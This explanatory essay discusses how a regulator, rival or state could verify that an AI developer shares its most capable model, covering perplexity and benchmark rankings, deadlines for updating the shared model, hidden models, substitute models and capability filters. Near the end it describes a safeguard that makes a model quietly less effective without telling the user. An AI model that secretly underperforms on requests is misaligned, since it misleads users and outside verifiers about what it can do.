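# How to verify that an AI developer shares its most capable model

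## The claim to be checked and why anyone would check it

Developers of advanced AI usually have a better model internally than any they offer to customers. Since 2025, several writers and organisations have proposed rules that would require a developer to give outsiders access to its best model, so that no firm alone holds the strongest AI. Under such a rule, the developer claims that the model it shares is its best. Someone has to check this claim because the developer has an incentive to share a slightly worse model. A rival that receives only the second-best model stays behind and may not know it.

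The verifier, meaning whoever checks the claim, could be a regulator enforcing a domestic law, a rival that shares its own best model and wants the same in return, or another state that has signed an agreement on AI and doubts that foreign companies comply with it. An independent assessor could do the work for any of them. A regulator can demand records and punish a refusal. A rival has the expertise to judge a model, but developers would be less willing to open their files to it than to anyone else. A state has to deal with a foreign government that may help its own companies hide their best models.

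### Weights, training and access

The kind of AI model at issue consists of weights, which are a very large set of learned numbers, and the code that runs them. Training sets these numbers in two stages. The first is pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In the second, post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*, its summary of an international scientific review.

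During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several such "snapshots" and a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards. One training effort thus produces several related models, some of which the developer never intends for customers.

A model also uses computing power each time it answers. This inference compute matters to a sharing rule because the same weights do better on hard problems with more of it, for instance by reasoning at greater length. Two parties with the same weights but unequal inference compute therefore do not have equal access to the model's capabilities.

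Outsiders normally use a model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The weights stay with the developer, and only the developer knows which weights produced the answer. That causes much of the difficulty in checking.

An AI developer's staff can use a model long before any customer can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Employees or the firm's automated systems then use it for their work, much of which is AI research. *Under the Radar*, from the think tank America First Policy Institute, cites Anthropic's own figures that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff produced eight times as much production code per person as they had on average before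 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. An internal model can therefore help build its successor, which is a large part of why exclusive use of it is valuable.

### Two proposals for sharing

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many people. A few executives or officials might not need that cooperation if they had exclusive use of AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking. The report therefore recommends that developers share AI capabilities with several independent parties.

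How widely a developer should share its model's capabilities depends on the capability. Forethought would make general skill in strategy public wherever possible, give cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and keep military capabilities from the public while several government bodies oversee them. Where a developer withholds general-purpose capabilities from the public, auditors, legislators from more than one party and other trusted outsiders should have the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. This standard is hard to verify because it requires comparing outsiders' access with that of the best-placed insider. It also covers more than access to the weights. Forethought warns that even when everyone may use a model, a few people can keep an exclusive advantage if they control most of the inference compute needed for its best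 performance.

Internal model transparency, a 2026 proposal, aims instead to reduce competitive pressure among AI developers. It would require a developer to serve any model it deploys internally to researchers at rival developers. A firm whose internal model is the best at AI research can use it to build better models in every other field, so its rivals feel compelled to automate their own research as fast as they can. If they could all use the same model, most of that advantage would disappear, along with much of the pressure to race. A firm might even prefer to let a competitor pay for the research model and spend its own money on, say, better scientific data.

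This proposal has a short-run drawback, because access to the leader's model would help lagging firms catch up and could speed up the whole field. It also leaves open how to stop a developer from serving a weakened version of its internal model, or from charging so much that no rival would use it.

Other proposals rely on public release or on government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legal speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a model from helping to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research. The America First Policy Institute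 includes among its options requiring a company to give government agencies access to a model as soon as it matches or beats the company's best other model. All of these rules fail if a developer can hide a better model.

### How long models stay inside the firm

The rules matter more because developers don't release models as soon as they have them. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, though some of that time went to post-training. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, another of its models was to stay unreleased for months, even though that model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, cites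 that model as one instance of a growing practice.

Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to guard against damage to the company's infrastructure. After a data leak revealed the model's existence, Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and even then offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues treat the case as typical in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, writing that frontier companies deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

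Suppose a duty to share the most capable model had been in force on 1 March 2026, and Anthropic had offered Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, as its best. The claim would almost certainly have been false, given the "striking leap" in test scores that Anthropic later reported for Mythos Preview. The public would have had no reason to doubt it until the leak three and a half weeks later. The same claim might have been true in early February, so a developer's statement about its best model is of little use unless it is dated and the developer has to renew it.

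Estimates of the typical gap are rougher. The America First Policy Institute estimates that the top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. Brinton tried to measure the gap in ability instead of time, using a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had dated each internal Anthropic model by the day most employees could use it. Brinton compared internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on AECI, the capability index in the chart. This result covers only one company and one index, and the points do not translate directly into how much more work the internal model could do. Still, it suggests that the Mythos Preview episode was not an isolated lapse.

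Two months is a significant lead among developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An internal lead of two months is therefore comparable to the gap between competitors, and a rival that receives the public model may be significantly behind the firm that supplied it.

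A lag alone is not evidence of hoarding, because staff need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to serve, as the America First Policy Institute points out. But Patel expects the motives to shift, because a company racing to automate its research would rather put its effort into that research than into preparing a release. As progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of weeks also means a larger difference in ability between internal and released models. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers may cut back external deployment for competitive gain, and that some systems may only ever be used inside the firm. Safety concerns can also be a reason to withhold a model. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear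 unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

These arguments are about incentives. The known cases so far mostly involve delayed or restricted release. There is no clear case of a developer keeping its best model secret for good, though if one had succeeded, we wouldn't know about it.

### Identity and completeness

A developer that says "This is our best model" makes two claims that need separate checks. An identity check establishes whether the model that answers outsiders' requests is the one the developer declared. A completeness check establishes whether the developer has a better model that it has not declared.

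A developer can pass one check and still break its duty to share its most capable model. It might declare its newest model honestly but serve a cheaper, weaker version through the API, which a completeness check would not detect. Or it might serve exactly the model it declared while its own researchers use a stronger one. It would then pass the identity check every time, but the rival would still not have access to the stronger model.

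The division follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. A "Prover" declares what it does with its large computing clusters. A "Verifier" must then establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which the paper calls checking that the declarations are correct and complete. The declarations concern computing work more than finished models, so a hidden model is treated as the product of work that the Prover concealed or misdescribed.

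Baker and colleagues also distinguish two rules that a state might adopt for sharing AI. Under the first, a developer shares a specific model, and the Verifier has to confirm that the outputs come from a model with the claimed specifications and performance, run on the intended input. Under the second, a developer shares its leading model, and the Verifier also has to confirm that this model outperforms the developer's other models. That comparison has to cover any models the developer hasn't disclosed, so the Verifier needs a way to check that the list of models is complete.

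A strong identity check cannot make up for a weak completeness check. As Baker and colleagues observe, a party that means to cheat will do so where the Verifier is least likely to catch it. Let $p_I$ be the probability that the identity check catches a substituted model and $p_C$ the probability that the completeness check catches a hidden one. The chance of catching a calculating cheat is then roughly

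$$\min(p_I, p_C).$$

If, for illustration, $p_I$ is 95% and $p_C$ is 20%, the arrangement as a whole catches about 20% of cheats, and raising $p_I$ to 99% does not change that. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out developers that cheat a little on both sides and developers that find the safer route too expensive.

In practice $p_C$ is likely to be the smaller number, because completeness requires proof that something does not exist. To check identity, the verifier can send requests to the shared model and compare the answers with what the declared model should produce. A completeness check has no such model to test. A single hidden model would refute the developer's claim, so the verifier can't confirm the claim by examining declared models, however many the developer honestly declares. Even a developer with nothing better in reserve would have trouble proving it, because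 the verifier may still wonder whether the records it opens are complete.

Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all of one resource that every frontier model needs. They choose computing power because AI chips have fewer other uses than electricity does and take up more space than stored data or algorithms. If the declared jobs account for everything the chips could have done, and there are no hidden chips, little computing power is left for an undeclared model. Baker and colleagues designed the method for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they do not promise to catch smaller jobs. A developer could therefore improve a declared model with further post-training that needs far less computing power, and keep the improved version to itself.

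The case for internal model transparency is more optimistic about verification. It argues that in a deal between the United States and China, the Americans would only need to confirm that a model available to researchers at a Chinese developer is also available to American researchers, and nobody would have to monitor data centres. This is a fair account of the identity check, but it assumes that the Americans have a reliable list of the models Chinese researchers use, and drawing up that list is the completeness check. The argument is right that the rule covers only models in internal deployment, and that a model thousands of employees use every day is hard to keep secret. A model that only a dozen researchers use, or that only the firm's automated systems call, is easier to hide.

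## Deciding which of a firm's models is the most capable

Even a verifier with a complete list of a developer's models would have to decide which one is the most capable. One model may be better at programming and another at biology. If the rule doesn't define "most capable", the developer can choose the definition, and it has an incentive to choose one that lets it withhold its more valuable model. The rule therefore has to define the term before anyone can check compliance.

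### Two models and three fields

Suppose a developer has two models, and a verifier scores both from 0 to 100 in three fields. These made-up scores show the problem:

| | Software engineering | Mathematics | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 69 | 68 |

If the developer must share only the model with the higher average score, whoever sets the weight of each field decides which model stays secret. If all fields count equally, the developer shares Model A, and outsiders never get Model B even though it is better in two of the three fields. If biology counts for half and the other fields for a quarter each, Model B scores higher, about 68 to 65. The developer then shares Model B and keeps Model A, which is much better at programming and so probably more useful for building the next model.

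The alternative is to share every model that no other model beats in every field. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. Neither Model A nor Model B beats the other in all three fields, so the developer has to share both. It could withhold a third model that scored 55, 65 and 45, because Model A beats it in every field. This rule needs no weights, and a developer can't use it to withhold a model that is best in only one field.

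The drawback is that the developer may have to share a lot of models. Take two equally good models whose scores in $k$ fields are independent of each other. The chance that neither beats the other everywhere is

$$1 - 2^{1-k},$$

which is 75% for three fields and 99.6% for nine. Real abilities are correlated, since a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, so the true chance is lower. But with a long list of fields, almost any model will be slightly ahead somewhere, perhaps only by luck in the test.

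It would help if the rule ignored leads below some margin and listed only the fields that matter for its purpose. For Forethought's worry about coups, those fields would be weapons design, strategy and hacking. For internal model transparency, skill at AI research might be enough, and with a single field the two rules pick the same model.

OpenAI may have faced this kind of choice when it launched GPT-5 and held back a mathematics model. If GPT-5 was better at most other things, neither model was simply "the most capable", and a rule requiring firms to share their top-scoring model could have let OpenAI keep the mathematics model to itself.

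A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. Better prompts, extra tools, further fine-tuning and more inference compute can all raise the score. Researchers call the use of these methods elicitation. The definition of "most capable" has to specify how much elicitation each model gets, or a developer could make an internal model look weak by testing it carelessly.

### Log-perplexity as a yardstick

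If one number captured a model's general ability, nobody would need to argue about fields and weights. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), posted on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a candidate for that number as part of a plan to pace AI development. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be. A sharing duty could work without that limit, because it needs only a number that ranks one firm's models correctly.

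Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a held-out text, meaning one that the model did not see in training. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, takes minus its natural logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

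$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $x_i$ given all the earlier ones. The result, $L$, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss when the model has only been pretrained. A lower $L$ is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 after "I really like", that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it assigns only 0.05, the token adds 3.0. Perplexity is $e^L$, so it ranks models in the same order as $L$.

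OpenAI published this number for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' digest of Pachocki's post. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. These differences look small partly because of the logarithm. The geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to the correct next token was about 37%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 and about 47% for the model at 0.76.

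The chart also includes an unreleased internal model that is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. A completeness check would be used to find this kind of model, though in this case OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

Pachocki argues for the metric on the grounds that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and later methods mostly harness it. If so, the model with the lowest log-perplexity has the most potential, whatever the developer has done with it so far. The metric is also convenient for a verifier, who needs only the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. Nobody has to write prompts, build tools or grade answers, so careless elicitation is much less likely to affect the result.

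Comparing firms is harder because each firm has its own tokenizer. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole page of text, so the sum in the formula is 900 for both. If one firm's tokenizer cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it doesn't reflect any difference in ability. O'Shei (2026) raises this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, and adds that vocabulary size and the test text also affect perplexity.

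A verifier can largely fix the tokenizer problem by dividing the sum by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. The choice of text is harder to fix. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to measure how well models predict text from 546 domains, because a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to others. For example, a model trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

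Most of this matters less within a single firm, because the developer can run all its models on the same text and knows which tokenizer each one uses. A verifier would still have to check how the comparison was made. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published chart may not correct for this. Firms also change their training data from one generation to the next. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses ten benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed text because it compares models trained on different datasets.

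### What the number leaves out

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity, even though GPT-5.2 is almost three years newer and far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect these gains because OpenAI measures it on the base model, the weights as they stand after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity either, as Pachocki acknowledges.

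Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same objection with more data. The figures below, from oaoage, set log-perplexity beside AECI, the capability index that Brinton used to compare internal and public models:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
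| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost tied on log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

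Log-perplexity ranks GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 is the more capable model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when it had announced o3 but not yet released it. If a law had required OpenAI to share its most capable model and had defined "most capable" by log-perplexity, OpenAI could have complied by sharing GPT-4.5 while keeping o3 for its own staff.

How much does the metric miss in general? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this with 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The capability score in this case was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Ivanov fitted the equation

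$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted so that tokenizers don't matter, and $t$ is the release date. The coefficient $c$ is then the yearly improvement that log-perplexity can't account for. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of the progress (52%) happened at fixed perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to closed models. If it does, a verifier who looked only at log-perplexity would be blind to about half of what makes a newer model better.

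*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong (2026)* shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. Suppose one model predicts eight of ten tokens correctly, giving the right token a probability of 0.6 each time, and gives the right token 0.3 in the two cases it gets wrong. Its log-perplexity is 0.65. Another model predicts nine correctly, giving the right token 0.9 each time, but gives the right token only 0.001 in the tenth case. The second model is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is 0.79 because its one confident mistake contributes most of the total.

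A developer that wants to avoid its duty to share a model could exploit this by deliberately making the model's score worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses the same example. A verifier would notice an infinite score immediately, but it would be much harder to spot a model made slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test.

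Supporters of the metric mostly accept that it is incomplete. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues would include it in a larger set of rules. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes two METR employees who favour it. Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric to track. The other, who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, considered it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. This argument also applies to ranking a firm's models, since its largest training run may not have produced its best model. The blog adds that the numbers don't have to be comparable between firms at first, as long as they show how models of the same family compare.

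OpenAI's curve falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this shape may be an artefact of the measurement. One version of the objection is that OpenAI tests on code and newer models' training focuses more on code, so they would improve faster on this test than in general. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, given that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

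Ivanov's data offer some evidence against the objection. Log-perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly across the 19 models, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. But these were open-weight models, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check on its models. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) treats the drop as real but less mysterious. gw's explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the delayed improvements then arrived together. The dispute matters for ranking because, if Ord is right, a model built for biology and trained on less code could look weaker than it is.

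Log-perplexity is better suited to flagging a model for further questions than to deciding which model a firm must share. If an internal model has a clearly lower log-perplexity than the shared one, the verifier should ask what the firm plans to do with it. The verifier learns very little if the two are equal, because one may still be more capable after another year of post-training.

### Benchmark indices

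A benchmark index combines scores from several tests of finished models, so it captures most of what log-perplexity misses. Version 5.0.1 of the widely watched Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Several of the tests let the model use tools and work through long tasks, which is much closer to what a firm's staff want from an internal model than predicting the next token.

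But the index is a weighted average, so it has the same problem as the top-scorer rule. Each category counts for 25%, which is reasonable, but different weights could reverse the order of two close models. Artificial Analysis also tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, so a model that was exceptional at one of these would get little or no credit for it in the main index. To apply the "no other beats everywhere" rule, a verifier would need the score on each test.

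The index also mixes ability with good behaviour. In its test of office automation, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks a "guardrail", a condition it was supposed to leave intact. Part of the general score depends on how rarely the model makes things up. This makes sense for customers, who want a reliable assistant, but under a sharing duty it could hide a more capable model. An internal model that completes more tasks but breaks more rules might score below the shared one, even though the firm's researchers, who can supervise it closely, get more out of it. A test for this purpose should report ability and behaviour separately.

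A benchmark can also no longer rank two models once both solve nearly every problem in it, and someone then has to write a harder one. Lorica observes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress. Log-perplexity has a milder form of this problem. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum that no model can go below, and nobody knows what it is. Larsen and colleagues list this unknown minimum among the weaknesses that Pachocki names.

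Finally, index scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an ECI score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, which is another reason for the rule to include a margin.

### When the duty begins

Even a perfect ranking goes out of date quickly because a developer's models keep improving, so the rule also has to name the event that brings a new model under the duty. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods such as reasoning at inference time. A trigger tied only to pretraining would miss models made more capable by those other methods.

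The end of training is the earliest of the obvious triggers for the duty to share a model. It would cover models that nobody uses yet, so a firm couldn't stockpile them. But if the duty started at the end of pretraining, OpenAI would have had to share GPT-4 about seven months before its release, possibly before much of its safety training. If it started at the end of post-training, a firm could avoid it by never finishing. The firm could run reinforcement learning on the same weights indefinitely, produce a better checkpoint every week, and let its staff use each one while calling the model unfinished. The rule could instead treat every checkpoint as a finished model, but then the firm would have to share a long series of models that it was about to discard.

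Starting the duty when staff first use a model fits the rule's purpose better, because that is when the firm starts to benefit. For Claude Mythos Preview, the duty would have begun on 24 February 2026. But "use" is hard to define. Researchers try out checkpoints during training to see whether the training is working, so the rule would have to exempt testing and cover real work, such as writing production code. It would also have to count the firm's automated systems as users. Even then, a firm that moves its staff to a better checkpoint every week would have to give outsiders a new model every week.

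Wide internal deployment is the hardest trigger to hide, and its date is the easiest to establish. It also produces fewer updates, because a firm is unlikely to switch its whole staff to every new checkpoint. But a firm could give its best checkpoint to the twenty people who design its training runs and an older one to everyone else. The model might be most valuable to those twenty people, so this trigger leaves open the most tempting way to cheat.

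There is a little evidence in METR's chart of Anthropic's models about how much difference a few weeks between checkpoints makes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models share dates with public ones and inferred that each pair consists of different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on AECI, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. That they share a pretrained model is one reader's inference, but the size of the gaps is plausible. Log-perplexity would not help to compare such checkpoints, because all checkpoints from one post-training run have the same base model.

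The trend also gives a rough idea of how often a firm should have to update the shared model. If its models improve by $r$ points a year and it hands over its current best every $d$ days, the lead of its own staff grows to at most

$$\frac{r \times d}{365}$$

points before the next update. With $r = 29$, that is 4.8 points for an update every 60 days, 2.4 points for every 30 days, and 0.6 points for every week. The 60-day figure is close to the average gap of 5 points that Brinton found between Anthropic's internal and public models. Monthly updates would therefore cut the typical lead by at least half. Going from monthly to weekly would remove less than two further points, while the firm would have to repeat its safety checks and serving work four times as often.

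Progress isn't this smooth. A new model like Mythos Preview can be far ahead of its predecessor on its first day, and a fixed monthly schedule could leave outsiders without it for weeks. The best compromise is probably to start the duty to share when the developer first uses a model for real work, require monthly updates, and demand an earlier update whenever an internal model leads the shared one by more than a set margin. The developer would then have to state specifically that, on a given date, no model that its staff or automated systems used for real work beat the shared model by more than, say, three points in any of the listed fields.

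## How a firm could share less than it has

A developer that has made such a statement can still give outsiders less than its own staff have. It can omit a model from the statement, or name the right model and then weaken the version outsiders get or limit how much they can use it. A verifier has to look for each method separately because the methods leave different evidence, and some leave hardly any outside the company.

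### Hidden models and stand-ins

The simplest method is to keep a more capable model undeclared. Outsiders then get none of its extra capability. They can't detect it through the API, because their requests never reach the hidden model. Any traces are inside the firm: computing jobs that can't be attributed to a declared model, employees who know about the hidden one, or research that moves faster than the declared models would allow.

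A developer could also declare its best model and answer requests with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem as ordinary API customers face it, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The stand-in might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, an unrelated model, or a compressed copy of the declared model, with weights stored at lower precision to save memory. It could also be a distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one's answers.

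How much outsiders lose depends on which model the firm substitutes. A compressed copy keeps most of the original's ability, while a model a tenth of the size may fail at the hard problems that made the original valuable. The substitute's answers have a different statistical pattern from the declared model's, but with a compressed copy the difference can be too small for simple tests to detect.

The provider can make even this trace harder to detect by sending only some requests to the stand-in. Replacing a small share of requests can still affect most of outsiders' long tasks, because each task takes many requests. If the declared model answers each request independently with probability $p$, the chance that it handles all $n$ requests in a task is $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, that is about 12%, so the stand-in answers at least one request in about 88% of such tasks.

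### The same weights with less behind them

An outsider can also get worse results from the right weights if the developer limits how long the model reasons, how much text it can consider at once (its context window), or which tools it can use. Stix and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases, along with the weights, as part of an "AI system" because they strongly affect what the system can do.

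There is some evidence that these extras matter more for stronger models. When Anthropic tested its models on the card game Slay the Spire in June 2026, letting them keep notes in files helped Claude Fable 5 three times more than it helped the older Claude Opus 4.8. This is only one game, but the newest models depend even more on these extras. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can direct more than a thousand subagents, AI agents that each take on part of a job. A customer whose account allowed only ten at a time would be using the same weights but could not run the same project.

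An identity check based only on weights would miss all of this. The verifier could look for answers that use fewer tokens than the developer's published results imply, or for a model that does well on short tasks and badly on long ones. Neither sign is conclusive, since a weaker substitute model also tends to fall behind most on long tasks. A more useful step would be to get the developer to state the reasoning limits, context window and tools that its own researchers use, and then ask for the same settings.

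### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

A developer can also put a filter in front of the model that blocks whole fields. The clearest current example is a pair of products that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and any customer can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in either field have to apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the system card and also found that the only difference was Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

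The safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and responses. In most of Anthropic's apps, when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

In most fields, Fable 5.2 performs almost as well as Mythos 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. In the filtered fields, Anthropic published scores only for Mythos, including 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios and 85.1% on a protein design task. A Fable customer with the same tasks would often get answers from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. Even the newer Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored only 67.6% on the cyberattack test.

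Averages over all customers hide this loss. When Anthropic launched the previous generation, it reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to another model. But in Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. A security team would find almost none of the model's cyber ability available, even though the average customer noticed nothing. Anthropic also told scientists that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, so drug developers faced the same problem.

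Approval for Mythos doesn't remove all the limits either. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the safeguards depend on the tier:

| Access | Who can get it | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any customer, without applying | No limit | None needed |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
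| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access adds developing attack tools, and Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems like power grids. The same weights are therefore available with at least four levels of cyber ability. By default, approved organisations may work only on their own code, products and infrastructure. They need separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

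Whether this arrangement would satisfy a sharing duty depends on what the duty covers. If it covers weights, Anthropic complies by offering Fable 5.2 to everyone. If it covers capabilities, as Forethought proposed, the verifier has to compare outsiders' access with that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5, the earlier version with safeguards lifted, and reported that it sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. The public had no equivalent. There may be good reasons for that, and a law could exempt dangerous abilities.

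Another filter matters more to a rival. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's technical guide for models up to Fable 5.1, includes a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing AI models. Internal model transparency is meant to give rivals the leader's best tool for AI research, and this filter restricts part of that use. It doesn't block all AI research, since Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as well suited to machine-learning experiments. A verifier would have to find out which research requests are refused.

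Declared filters are easy to see in a model's responses. Under Anthropic's system, a refusal normally comes with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and if another model answers instead, the response includes that model's name. A verifier could send a few hundred realistic requests in each field and count how many the best model answered. Because the developer supplies the labels, this test works only for filters it discloses.

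### Filters that outsiders can't see

Fable 5 originally had a filter without any such label. Its system card of 9 June 2026 described a safeguard against requests for help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure for a large training run. Anthropic stated that the safeguard would not be visible to the user and that Fable 5 would be less effective instead of switching to another model. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the passage at length.

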